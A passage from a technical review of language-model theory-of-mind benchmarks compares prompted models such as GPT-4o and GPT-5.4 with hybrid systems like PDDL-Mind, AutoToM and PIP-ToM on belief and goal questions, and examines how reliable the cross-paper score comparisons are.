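*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests state tracking in conversations that people leave and rejoin. It asks what someone believes, who knows a certain fact, and who could answer a certain question, all of which require the same reasoning. A model that correctly describes what a participant missed, but then includes her among the people who know it, has not understood her situation. The 80.0% is an average over the three kinds of question, so it is not comparable with the much lower FANToM scores in the ThoughtTracing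 experiments, where a model had to answer every question about a conversation correctly.

For comparison, the method in *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* (2024) has the language model describe the state of the world after each part of the story, and no program checks the description. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists percentage scores by question type. Every method in the table uses GPT-4o.

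| Question type | GPT-4o alone | Discrete World Models | AutoToM | PDDL-Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA: belief | 55.7 | 46.0 | 96.7 | 91.0 |
| MMToM-QA: goal | 32.3 | 28.5 | 69.3 | 85.7 |
| MuMA-ToM: belief | 85.3 | 76.7 | 88.3 | 88.7 |
| MuMA-ToM: social goal | 57.0 | 53.3 | 77.0 | 92.0 |
| MuMA-ToM: belief about the other's goal | 48.3 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 83.3 |

When GPT-4o wrote its own record of events, it did worse than GPT-4o alone on four of the five question types. It did better on all five with a record that a program had checked.

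PDDL-Mind's largest lead over AutoToM is on goal questions, where one would expect Bayesian inference to help most. Working from text alone, PDDL-Mind also did better on these questions than the people in Jin and colleagues' experiment who had only the text. Those people got 74% of the goal questions right.

Yi and colleagues also tested PDDL-Mind with parts removed. In one version, the language model still translated the story into actions, but no program checked them or updated the state. This version scored close to systems such as AutoToM and ThoughtTracing, which suggests that much of what those systems contribute is a tidy list of events. In the other version, the model did not get the seven actions, and it was unreliable at working out what kinds of action there are and what each one changes. The researchers conclude that translating the story accounts for a substantial share of PDDL-Mind's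 gain and checked state tracking for most of the rest, with only a small gap left for reasoning about beliefs.

The gain also held for Kimi-K2-Instruct, an open model, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On MMToM-QA, Claude scored 69.4% without the record and 90.9% with it. Its accuracy on goal questions rose from 51.5% to 89.0%, while its accuracy on belief questions stayed at about 93%. Four of the seven question types are about goals, so the rise on those questions accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

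### The challenge to hybrid systems

Before any Bayesian inference begins, BIP-ALM turns the scene into symbols, LIMP lists everyone's actions, and AutoToM writes a timeline. If GPT-4o can answer nearly nine out of ten questions once it has a good record of events, the hybrids' lead over prompted models may come from keeping such a record rather than from the inference. This objection applies particularly to AutoToM, because Zhang and colleagues did not test GPT-4o with AutoToM's timeline alone.

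LIMP is harder to explain this way, because GPT-4o did poorly on MuMA-ToM even with a correct list of everyone's actions. PDDL-Mind's record also includes what each person had seen and heard by each point. If Jessica has seen that the magazine isn't in the cabinet but tells Kevin it is, the record shows what she saw next to what she said. That could make her lie much easier to recognise, and it may be why PDDL-Mind reached 92% on questions about social goals.

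Other experiments kept the record of events fixed and changed only the inference, and their results favour the hybrids. Gelpí and colleagues described a person choosing among three restaurants. She starts in a room where she can see that the Chinese restaurant is open, walks on past the Mexican one, which is also open, finds the Japanese one closed, and goes back to eat Chinese. At every step, GPT-4o received a correct description of which room she was in, what she could see from there and which of the visible restaurants were open.

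The best of the 20 hypotheses is that she likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o gave this a probability of 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when it reasoned step by step. The probability was 48.4% when GPT-4o estimated only how likely each move was under each hypothesis and the system then applied Bayes' rule. Two other prompting methods, which have the model reason or reflect in rounds, raised the probability that she preferred Chinese food, apparently because she ended up eating it. The researchers tested only one route, ten times per method, and GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. But poor tracking of events can't explain the gap, because every method had the same facts. The LIRAS experiment supports the same conclusion, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did far worse than the Bayesian engine of Ying and colleagues when given the same symbolic description.

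The disagreement probably arises because the tasks require different information from the record. In the restaurant and maze experiments, the answer depends on how strongly each step favours one hypothesis over another. Many of MMToM-QA's goal questions are simpler. In questions like the one about Mary, the person has seen the wrong object and left it behind, but has not yet seen the right one. This is also true when she is walking towards a container that holds an unseen object. The model can answer such a question almost by looking it up in PDDL-Mind's list of seen objects, as long as it applies the convention that people don't want what they leave behind.

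The list is not enough without such a principle. Liao and colleagues tested a shortcut that scores each answer by how well it matches what the person had seen or could remember. The shortcut could handle 290 of the 300 belief questions in MMToM-QA and answered all 290 correctly. It could handle 185 of the 300 goal questions but answered only 66% of those correctly. Their system used Bayesian inference on the remaining goal questions and scored 84%, though those questions may have differed in difficulty.

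### Looking for hints in the prompts

The convention matters so much that stating it in PDDL-Mind's prompts could have given the answer away. The prompt templates in the paper's appendix contain no advice on how to infer a goal, but the template for the third call has a slot for "notes" right after the question, and the appendix doesn't give their wording. If the notes for goal questions included the convention, some of the gain would come from that hint and not from the record. The appendix's long example with Karen contains no note, and the model's answer there goes against the convention.

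Another reason to doubt that the whole gain comes from better state tracking is that Karen's story has only four events that matter, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 should have no trouble following them. Its high score on belief questions is only weak evidence that it can follow the story, because many of those questions can be answered from the last action alone. But a model that strong is unlikely to lose track of a few opened cupboards often enough to score at chance on goals. The record may instead help by drawing attention to the right fact. In the story, the contents of the microwave are given in one place, and Karen opens and closes it in another. In the record, "crisps" appears on a list of things she has seen, just before she shuts the door.

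To separate these explanations, one could give Claude the original story without the record, adding a sentence that says people usually take the object they want when they see it. If its accuracy on goal questions then rose to nearly 89%, its errors would have come from missing this convention rather than from losing track of events.

### Seven actions for three benchmarks

Yi and colleagues wrote the seven actions with these benchmarks in mind, and they acknowledge that the gains may partly reflect how well the actions fit the benchmarks. For example, someone who opens a container in PDDL-Mind sees everything in it, just as in the simulator behind MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. A real person might miss the crisps behind the salmon, and the record would then be wrong about what she knows.

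The hybrids also depend on hand-written rules, so PDDL-Mind's dependence on them doesn't put it at a disadvantage. But it does limit the claim that correct state tracking is enough. The version without the predefined actions shows that a language model can't yet reliably write suitable rules for itself, and a household helper would regularly meet situations that the seven predefined actions don't cover.

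Hiding something is one such case. To tell whether Alice is hiding Bob's book or putting it away, an observer has to judge how much she would mind his finding it, and none of PDDL-Mind's actions or facts represents that. Yi and colleagues suggest that future tests include verbs like "hide" and stories in which the same verb has different effects. They argue that current benchmarks mostly test keeping track of events, because these benchmarks reuse a few simple rules under different wording. They don't claim that theory of mind in general is only keeping track of events.

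They also object to measuring a task's difficulty by how many states an observer has to track, the complexity measure that accompanies Discrete World Models. The number of states depends on what the observer already knows. A person looking at a Picasso portrait sees a face, while an intelligent alien who had never seen a face would have to track many separate shapes. Benchmarks avoid this problem only because their small vocabulary fixes in advance what counts as a state.

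### Karen and the crisps

Yi and colleagues examined 40 of PDDL-Mind's failures and classified 27 as reasoning errors. The rest came from mistranslating the story. In one of those, David walks to a kitchen cabinet, which the language model translated as leaving the kitchen for a place called "cabinet". The program then placed him where he could not open anything, so the record stopped there and the third call had almost no information to use.

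Reasoning errors make up a high share partly because the record had already prevented most other kinds of error. If the same proportions hold across MMToM-QA, PDDL-Mind still gets about 8 questions in 100 wrong because of bad reasoning and 4 because of bad translation. GPT-4o alone gets 56 in 100 wrong.

One of the reasoning errors came on a question about whether Karen has been trying to get a bag of crisps or a remote control. The record correctly shows that she saw the crisps in the microwave and closed the door, so the expected answer is the remote control, but the model chose the crisps. Yi and colleagues describe this as taking "saw the crisps but did not take them" as a sign that she wanted them. The model's written reasoning is a little better than that, because it includes the point that leaving the crisps suggests she was looking for something else. But the model still concluded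 that she wanted the crisps, because nothing she did pointed to a remote control.

So the model had found both relevant facts but weighed them wrongly. Searching a fridge and a microwave does suggest food. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that this search is five times as likely if Karen wants crisps as if she wants a remote control. Suppose also that the probability of her closing the microwave without taking the crisps is 0.05 if she wants them and 0.95 if she doesn't. With equal priors, the odds in favour of crisps are 5 × 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.26, so the posterior is 0.21 for the crisps and 0.79 for the remote control. The kitchen search would have to be 19 times as likely under crisps for the two goals to be equally probable.

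Inverse planning carries out this step, while PDDL-Mind leaves it to the language model. PDDL-Mind also returns only a chosen answer, without a degree of confidence, so its score would be the same whether GPT-4o's confidence in that answer was low or nearly complete.

The model's hesitation is also understandable, since few people look for a remote control in a microwave. The simulated people in MMToM-QA do, because they start by thinking that an object could be anywhere. According to de Haan and colleagues, the ThoughtTracing experiments replaced the names of objects and places in MMToM-QA with letters because some violated common sense. At high effort, o3-mini scored about 7 points higher on that version than in the AutoToM comparison. Everyday knowledge about where things belong may therefore mislead the models on some of these questions, but this is weak evidence because the two tests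 used different samples of questions and different input.

### Does this habit explain the low goal scores?

Most of the older models' shortfall on MMToM-QA's goal questions came from questions like Mary's. GPT-4 got 34% of the goal questions right, 16 points below chance, and questions like Mary's accounted for about three quarters of that shortfall. The proportion is nearly the same for GPT-4V.

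GPT-4V's scores also show that missing information does not cause the mistake. On questions like Mary's, it scored 4% when Jin and colleagues gave it both the video and the text, but 48% with the video alone. The text describes what is in the container. Without it, GPT-4V could not mistake the crisps for the goal and could only guess. People did better with both (83%) than with the video alone (77%).

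Better state tracking did not end the habit at that time either. SymbolicToM, from *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023), was an early attempt to fix language models' errors by tracking the state outside the model. In Jin and colleagues' test, it raised GPT-4's accuracy on false-belief questions from 12% to 61%, but accuracy on questions like Mary's fell from 3% to zero.

The explanation is less certain for newer models. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored only somewhat below chance on questions like Mary's, so they did not make this mistake nearly every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 51.5%, and GPT-5.4, at 49.7%, are at chance on goal questions overall. They could be close to guessing on every type, or they could do well on some types and fail systematically on others. A model that got every question like Mary's wrong would still average 50% if it scored 67% on the other three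 types.

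## GPT-5.4 alone and with explicit inference: the PIP-ToM results

GPT-5.4 appears to be the newest model tested on the household questions both alone and as the backbone of a hybrid. Liao and colleagues ran both tests, using PIP-ToM as the hybrid, which adds hand-written checks to the kind of calculation AutoToM does. Their results are evidence on whether explicit inference still helps a model that gets most of these questions right by itself.

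### Keeping each person's evidence apart

In the paper's main example, Jessica sends Kevin to a bedroom cabinet for a magazine that she knows is on the table. A system that judges Jessica from the whole story may wrongly count something that only Kevin found out as evidence about her. It may also take what she told Kevin as a sign of where she thinks the magazine is, when it shows only what she wanted him to think.

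PIP-ToM keeps a separate store of events for each person. It adds an event to a person's store only if that person saw it, heard it or did it, and labels it with its source. It keeps its own estimates of the person's beliefs out of the store so that it can't later mistake a guess for an observation.

Next, the language model and a set of fixed rules turn each answer option into a claim with standard fields, such as whose mind it is about, whether it concerns a belief or a goal, and which object it involves. The type of claim determines which evidence counts. The system uses what Jessica saw to judge claims about her beliefs about the home, and what she did to judge claims about her goals. To judge whether she is helping Kevin, it combines what she knew, what she told him and where he would go as a result.

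Fixed rules then compare this evidence with the claim and produce a factor. It is above 1 if the evidence supports the claim, below 1 if the evidence goes against it, and exactly 1 if nothing relevant is in the store. PIP-ToM applies the factor to the hybrid's local score:

new score = min(1, old score × factor)

The old score comes from the probability that the language model gives to one of two answers, much as in LIMP and AutoToM. In a made-up example, "Jessica is helping" scores 0.6 and "Jessica is hindering" scores 0.5, so helping has a share of 0.6 / 1.1 = 0.545. Jessica's store shows that she had seen the magazine on the table, so the rules multiply the score for "helping" by 0.5. This lowers the score to 0.3 and the share to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, which changes the system's answer to "hindering". If the same conflict halves two of the scores that the hybrid multiplies together, the share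 falls to 0.15 / 0.65 = 0.231.

In Bayesian terms, the factor acts as an extra piece of evidence whose likelihood the researchers set by hand. But the language model's score may already reflect the same event, in which case the event counts twice. This can give the right answer the highest probability but make the posterior too confident. Liao and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show whether PIP-ToM's probabilities are well calibrated.

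### GPT-5.4 with and without the hybrid

PIP-ToM and AutoToM used the same written descriptions of the videos. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | MuMA-ToM | MMToM-QA | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.50 | 93.00 | – |
| GPT-4o alone | 63.55 | 44.00 | 50.00 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 81.44 | 83.00 | 72.50 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 92.56 | 95.00 | 95.00 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 85.45 | 73.84 | 87.00 |
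| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 94.56 | 95.50 | 95.50 |

GPT-5.4 alone beats AutoToM with GPT-4o on MuMA-ToM and Hi-ToM but not on MMToM-QA. Liao and colleagues did not run AutoToM with GPT-5.4, so it is unknown whether that combination would still improve on GPT-5.4 alone.

PIP-ToM improves on GPT-5.4 alone, but by much less than it improves on GPT-4o. The gains are 9, 22 and 8.5 points with GPT-5.4, compared with 29, 51 and 45 with GPT-4o. A stronger model leaves less room for improvement, so it helps to compare the share of errors removed. PIP-ToM removes between 63% and 83% of GPT-5.4's errors and between 80% and 91% of GPT-4o's.

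Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 in PIP-ToM makes little difference, adding 2 points on MuMA-ToM and half a point on each of the other benchmarks.

GPT-5.4's scores may also depend on how long it reasoned. Liao and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the reasoning version, but they put the model settings in a supplement and report only one run of GPT-5.4 on its own. When Gong and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of o3, an older OpenAI model, its accuracy on Hi-ToM changed by more than 14 points. A different reasoning setting could shrink or widen PIP-ToM's lead.

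### Belief questions are nearly solved and goal questions are not

GPT-5.4's average on MMToM-QA combines two very different results. The table below compares them with those of other prompted models. GPT-4's scores come from Jin and colleagues' original test, o3-mini's from the AutoToM comparison, Claude's from Yi and colleagues, and the rest from Liao and colleagues.

| Model | Belief questions | Goal questions |
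|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 55.67 | 32.33 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 88.7 | 40.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.00 | 49.67 |
| People | 97.5 | 88.5 |

On belief questions, GPT-5.4 alone has reached human level, and PIP-ToM adds less than 2 points. On goal questions, GPT-5.4 alone got 149 of 300 right, about what guessing would give. GPT-4o got only 97 right, far fewer than guessing would give, so it must have had a consistent tendency to pick the wrong object. The newer model has therefore improved only from below chance to chance on these questions. With PIP-ToM, GPT-5.4 scores 91.33% on them, so nearly all of PIP-ToM's benefit to GPT-5.4 on this benchmark comes from goal questions.

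GPT-5.4 can infer goals. On MuMA-ToM, it scored 84.67% on questions about whether one person is helping or hindering another and 82.00% on questions about what one person thinks the other wants, compared with 57.00% and 48.33% for GPT-4o. MuMA-ToM's questions state part of the person's mental state, and the answer follows from that. Many goal questions in MMToM-QA depend instead on the convention behind the example of Karen and the crisps, that people don't want what they leave behind.

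*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) tests two prompts relevant to this explanation. The first tells the model to assume that each answer is true and look for contradictions with the story. This is an informal version of the central step in inverse planning, such as asking whether Karen would have shut the microwave on the crisps if she had wanted them. This prompt raised GPT-5.4's MMToM-QA score from 48.67% to 63.33%. The second prompt includes seven rules. One of them, that a person who believes she has found what she wants takes it instead of searching further, is close to the missing convention. GPT-5.4 scored 62.83% with this prompt.

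If GPT-5.4 had lacked only the convention, the second prompt should have helped more. But the experiment tests this only approximately. The rule was one of several in a long prompt, and it was about predicting actions rather than inferring goals from them. Qian and colleagues also don't give separate scores for belief and goal questions. On MuMA-ToM, both prompts lowered GPT-5.4's score, from 75.67% to 68.44% with the first and 64.78% with the second.

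### AutoToM with small backbones

Liao and colleagues also tested two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Random guessing would score 33% on MuMA-ToM and 50% on MMToM-QA.

| Backbone and method | MuMA-ToM | MMToM-QA | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 48.33 | 58.17 | 53.00 |
| AutoToM with Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.78 | 65.00 | 39.00 |
| PIP-ToM with Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.11 | 84.17 | 87.00 |
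| InternVL3.5-8B alone | 47.78 | 35.00 | 44.00 |
| AutoToM with InternVL3.5-8B | 30.11 | 62.67 | 35.00 |
| PIP-ToM with InternVL3.5-8B | 83.89 | 87.33 | 79.50 |

AutoToM made both models worse on MuMA-ToM and Hi-ToM. It multiplies many small judgments from its backbone, so a weak backbone does more harm than when it picks an answer directly. LIMP had the same problem with Llama 3.1 8B. MMToM-QA is easier for a weak backbone because AutoToM can often settle a belief question from the last action alone. It is much simpler to judge whether someone would open a microwave that she thinks has no salmon in it than to judge whether a remark fits a wish to mislead.

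So explicit inference is no cheap substitute for a strong language model unless something else, such as CLIPS's planner, supplies the likelihoods.

PIP-ToM's results with the same two models look like a counterexample, since Qwen3-VL-8B goes from 38% to 85% on MuMA-ToM, but they are easier to understand if the factors supply most of the answers. As an invented example, suppose Qwen's judgments are uninformative and all three options score 0.5. Multiplying one option's score by a factor of 1.5 and each of the others by 0.5 gives the first a share of 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6, so the system picks it even though Qwen's judgments favor none of them. AutoToM's near-chance score suggests that Qwen's own judgments do contribute little here. Qwen still has to help turn the answers into claims, which is easier.

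### Where PIP-ToM's gain comes from

Liao and colleagues tested two reduced versions of PIP-ToM with GPT-4o, one that used the whole story in place of the personal stores and one that dropped the claim types and the factors. The last column gives AutoToM's scores for comparison.

| Question type | Full PIP-ToM | No personal stores | No claim types or factors | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuMA-ToM: belief | 96.67 | 96.00 | 86.83 | 88.33 |
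| MuMA-ToM: social goal | 84.33 | 84.67 | 67.67 | 77.00 |
| MuMA-ToM: belief about the other's goal | 96.67 | 87.67 | 86.34 | 79.00 |
| MMToM-QA: belief | 99.67 | 97.67 | 96.67 | 96.67 |
| MMToM-QA: goal | 90.33 | 76.00 | 70.50 | 69.33 |

Without its hand-written claim types and factors, PIP-ToM scores almost exactly the same as AutoToM on MMToM-QA. Its improvement of about 20 points on goal questions therefore depends on these additions, not on better Bayesian inference.

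The stores help most on MMToM-QA's goal questions and on questions about what one person thinks another wants. They make no difference on questions about social goals, which is surprising because Liao and colleagues use a social-goal question, Jessica's lie, to explain why the stores are needed. They examined 121 questions that only the full version answered correctly and judged that 63% of the reduced version's answers relied on information from the whole story or on events the person could not have known about.

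Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, found a related weakness in prompted models, which had trouble working out which facts each character in a story had access to. The models had to list and label every belief in 895 short stories, instead of answering one question about each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answer key, after the researchers had compared its annotations of 21 other stories with human ones, so some of the models' apparent errors may be disagreements with Claude.

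The Bayesian part of PIP-ToM improves its accuracy. When Liao and colleagues ranked answers only by how well they matched the stored evidence, the system got 76.00% of the questions about another person's goal right, compared with 96.67% for full PIP-ToM. But they did not test GPT-5.4 choosing answers by itself with the personal stores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 89% on MMToM-QA's goal questions with PDDL-Mind's checked record and no explicit posterior, so GPT-5.4 with the stores might well have come close to PIP-ToM's 91%.

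The factors are harder to assess. Liao and colleagues write that they did not tune them to individual questions, but the factors could still have been fitted to a benchmark. The factor tables and the rules specific to each task are in the supplement. In a check with GPT-5.4, making all the active factors 25% weaker or stronger changed accuracy by only about 1 point on average, so their exact sizes evidently matter little. The check did not test the more important choice of which evidence should raise or lower which claim.

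Qian and colleagues' results show how much such choices can affect scores. They wrote a program that reads the stories, tracks what each person knows and picks an answer by fixed rules, without any language model. One rule is that a person who keeps searching after opening a container has not found what she wants there. They refined the program using the test questions, but not the answers. It scored 91.33% on MMToM-QA, 93.67% on MuMA-ToM and 86.42% on Hi-ToM. On BigToM, whose stories are more varied, it scored 6.75%, far below chance.

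These benchmarks are regular enough for a few rules to nearly solve them. The program scored 93.67% on MuMA-ToM using only text, even though Shi and colleagues designed the benchmark to require the video too. The questions and answer options probably contain many clues to the answers. A score of 95% from a hybrid with task-specific rules is therefore weak evidence that it would understand people in a different environment.

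With the same backbone, PIP-ToM generally used about as many tokens as AutoToM or fewer. Liao and colleagues did not compare its token use with that of GPT-5.4 alone, so it is unclear how many extra tokens PIP-ToM needed to be more accurate than the prompted model.

### The same system with different scores

Papers in this area often copy one another's baselines, and the numbers don't always mean the same thing.

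| System and benchmark | Accuracy | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMToM-QA | 44.0 | Zhang and colleagues: combined video and text |
| GPT-4o, MMToM-QA | 61.4 | Yi and colleagues: step-by-step reasoning, text only, 50 questions per type |
| GPT-5.4, MMToM-QA | 73.8 | Liao and colleagues: combined video and text |
| GPT-5.4, MMToM-QA | 48.7 | Qian and colleagues: text only |
| BIP-ALM, MMToM-QA | 76.7 | Jin and colleagues: fine-tuned LLaMA 2 |
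| BIP-ALM, MMToM-QA | 56.2 | Zhang and colleagues: GPT-4o, no fine-tuning |
| People, MMToM-QA | 93.0 | Video and text |
| People, MMToM-QA | 82.5 | Text only |

PIP-ToM had information from the video, so it should be compared with the human score of 93.0%. Yi and colleagues used only the text and compare PDDL-Mind with the human score of 82.5%.

The two scores reported for BIP-ALM come from different systems with the same name. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues listed BIP-ALM at 76.7% and AutoToM at 75.5%. The published version lists BIP-ALM, now with GPT-4o, at 56.2% and AutoToM at 83.0%, so AutoToM went from trailing by 1.2 points to leading by 26.8. Liao and colleagues list BIP-ALM at 77.5% with GPT-4o as its backbone, but that score appears to be from the fine-tuned LLaMA 2 version.

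The two tests of GPT-4o used different prompts and inputs, and nobody has separated their effects. The scores differed mostly on belief questions, where GPT-4o scored 55.67% in one test and 85.3% in the other. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 on belief questions therefore depends partly on how researchers ran GPT-4o. On goal questions, GPT-4o scored below chance in both tests.

The averages also use different weights. MMToM-QA has 300 belief questions of three types and 300 goal questions of four types. Yi and colleagues sampled the seven types equally, so their averages for prompted models give more weight to goal questions, which are harder. If beliefs and goals had equal weight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would average 72.4% instead of 69.4%, close to GPT-5.4's 73.8%. PDDL-Mind's averages in the same table appear to weight beliefs and goals equally already, which overstates its lead over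 GPT-4o by about 3 points.

GPT-5.4's two scores are 25 points apart. Qian and colleagues gave it less information than Liao and colleagues did. GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller and older OpenAI model, beat it on all three of Qian and colleagues' benchmarks, which suggests they may also have allowed it little or no long reasoning. They report 75.67% for GPT-5.4 on MuMA-ToM and 72.08% on Hi-ToM, both below AutoToM's scores, and in their tests it does not beat the older hybrid model on any of the three benchmarks. Liao and colleagues' comparison is fairer on the household videos because GPT-5.4 and AutoToM had the same descriptions. On Hi-ToM, Qian and colleagues used all 1,200 questions, while AutoToM's score comes from a sample of 200.

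With shifts this large, a lead of 10 or even 20 points between two papers means little. Scores can be compared safely only within one paper, with the same input and questions, and preferably the same backbone. The comparison of GPT-5.4 with and without PIP-ToM meets that standard apart from the unknown reasoning settings, and so does the comparison of the small models with and without AutoToM. GPT-5.4's belief and goal scores can also be compared safely, since both come from the same run. Comparing PIP-ToM's 95.5% with PDDL-Mind's 88.3% is unsafe because the input, sample and backbone all differ.

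### Models newer than GPT-5.4

Qian and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only with their rules. With those rules, even Llama 3.1 8B scored above 95% on both household benchmarks, so we can learn little about the models from these results.

*Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60% on a sample of FANToM, by the strict measure that counts whole conversations. GPT-4 scored 12.3% in 2023. The post gives 87.5% as the human score on this measure, but Yi and colleagues treat that figure as the human average per question and write that people score lower on the strict measure.

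*Jev-ToM* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest model in any of these tests. It scored 76.2% on 1,309 questions about goals, desires and intentions, but only 63.5% on 4,178 belief questions drawn from several benchmarks. GPT-3.5, from 2023, scored 74.4% on the first set and 66.9% on the second, which suggests that the test format held the newer model back. No one seems to have published MMToM-QA goal scores for a prompted model newer than GPT-5.4, so it is unknown whether later models still do no better than guessing on those questions.

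## Inferring a goal while the person is still acting

A model answering a question about Mary and the crisps has the whole story, two answers to choose from and no deadline. A helper in Ana's kitchen has to work out what she wants while she is still looking for it, without a list of options. If the helper waits until she opens the dishwasher, it is too late to save her the trip, but if it acts on the first weak hint, it may carry an apple to the table while she is looking for a mug.

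Most experiments on this problem measure speedup:

speedup = steps the person needs alone / steps she needs with the helper − 1

If Ana needs 60 steps alone and 50 with a helper, the speedup is 20%. If the helper gets in her way and she needs 66 steps, the speedup is −9%. A helper is also useless if its best guess about her goal keeps changing, because it turns around before it has fetched anything. Some of these difficulties also applied to CLIPS, but it could use a spoken request, whereas here the person says nothing.

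### Training examples, observed actions and computation

Researchers call a method sample-efficient if it performs well with little data. In goal inference, this can mean needing fewer training examples, fewer observed actions or less computation, and a method that needs less of one often needs more of another.

Training examples are the recorded behaviour that a system learns from before it observes the person. BIP-ALM's small language model learned from 20,000 samples, while CLIPS and AutoToM need none beyond what their language models were already trained on. Observed actions are those the system must see this particular person take before it infers her goal correctly. When Ana was choosing between the mug and the apple, two steps raised the mug's probability from 0.5 to 0.982. Computation is the number of calls, tokens or seconds that each new inference takes. AutoToM's average of 27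 calls is practical for one question, but a helper that made 27 calls at each of 50 steps would need 1,350.

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, describe the usual trade-off between imitating behaviour and inverse planning. A neural network that imitates recorded behaviour is fast, but it needs a lot of data and performs poorly in new surroundings. Inverse planning can work from a few actions, but it is slow because it must work out how the person would pursue each possible goal.

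### How many actions a model has to see

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy grows with the number of observed actions. They gave four language models the rules of a small world in PDDL, the starting state, a list of candidate goals and some of the actions an agent had taken. Each model had to give every goal a probability and name the most likely one, or several if they tied. The prompts were zero-shot, meaning they contained no worked examples.

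The comparison method was a recogniser based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. Anyone making tea has to boil water, so boiling water is a landmark of making tea. The recogniser finds the landmarks of each goal in advance and then counts:

score of a goal = landmarks observed so far / all landmarks of that goal

If Ana has completed two of the four landmarks for tea and one of the five for pasta, tea scores 0.5 and pasta 0.2. This method uses knowledge about planning, but it isn't inverse planning because it doesn't use costs, likelihoods or a posterior.

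The problems came from four domains. Blocks World, in which an agent stacks blocks, has about 20 candidate goals. Campus has short plans and only two goals. Driverlog, which involves delivering packages, and Dock-Worker Robots, which involves moving containers, have about seven goals each. Plans in Dock-Worker Robots average 52 actions. There were 429 problems at each level of partial observation and 163 with the full plan observed.

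An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was among those the model named. Precision gives less credit for longer lists, so naming four goals, one of them right, scores 25%. The table shows average percentages over all problems.

| Actions observed | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 10% | 44.8 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 44.3 | 3.0 |
| Accuracy, 30% | 59.4 | 68.5 | 37.1 | 31.9 | 7.0 |
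| Accuracy, 50% | 69.0 | 76.7 | 45.5 | 36.4 | 6.8 |
| Accuracy, 70% | 87.4 | 85.6 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 21.2 |
| Accuracy, 100% | 98.8 | 96.9 | 78.5 | 44.8 | 24.5 |
| Precision, 10% | 39.4 | 27.6 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 3.0 |
| Precision, 50% | 63.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 | 22.6 | 6.3 |
| Precision, 100% | 89.1 | 94.2 | 66.3 | 32.1 | 23.9 |

When only a tenth of the actions are visible, the landmark recogniser has much higher precision than GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. GPT-OSS-20B can look better because it named 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the recogniser. Picking goals at random would give a precision of about 10% on these problems, so GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 inferred very little from the sparsest evidence.

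GPT-4o's accuracy is the same with 10% of the plan as with 100%, but its precision doubles because it names fewer goals without missing the right one more often. Gusmão and colleagues are therefore too harsh in concluding that it does not improve with more evidence, though the result is still poor. GPT-5.4's score of 78.5% with the full plan is also surprisingly low, since a model that sees every action only has to carry out the plan and check which goal the final state satisfies. In one Blocks World problem, GPT-5.4 had all the actions but failed to track the state, and described a completely wrong stack of ten blocks.

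GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, probably beat GPT-5.4 because it reasoned for longer. It wrote between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900. The required answer put the probabilities before the explanation, so a model that did not reason before answering had to give probabilities without working through the problem. GPT-5.4's short output suggests that it did little or no reasoning beforehand. Qwen's scores reflect a different problem, which is that it often returned nothing.

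The results are weaker evidence about early guesses than the percentages suggest, because Gusmão and colleagues chose the visible actions at random from the whole plan. For a ten-action plan, 30% might be actions 2, 6 and 9. A helper watching Ana would have seen actions 1, 2 and 3, which usually reveal less. The prompt also did not mention that actions might be missing. Qwen sometimes called the sequence impossible and gave no answer, and GPT-OSS-20B once gave every goal the same probability for that reason. The landmark recogniser only counts landmarks, so it does not have this problem. It was also the fastest, at about 3 seconds per problem. GPT-4o took about 10 seconds, GPT-5.4 about 16, and GPT-OSS-20B around 100 or more on a single older graphics card.

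### A routine written as a program

Jha and colleagues reduce the number of observed actions needed in a different way. They assume that much everyday behaviour follows a routine, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. Their system, ROTE, tries to write that routine as a short Python program instead of inferring a goal.

A language model reads the observed steps and writes many candidate programs. ROTE then weighs them by Bayes' rule. Each program predicts exactly one action at every step, and ROTE allows for a small error rate ε:

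P(action | program) = 1 − ε if the program predicts the action, and ε / (number of actions − 1) if it does not

Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1. A correct prediction then has a likelihood of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.02. If two programs start out equally likely and differ only on one step, which one of them gets wrong, the other has a posterior of 0.9 / 0.92 = 0.978. ROTE predicts the next action by running the best programs and weighting their predictions by their posteriors.

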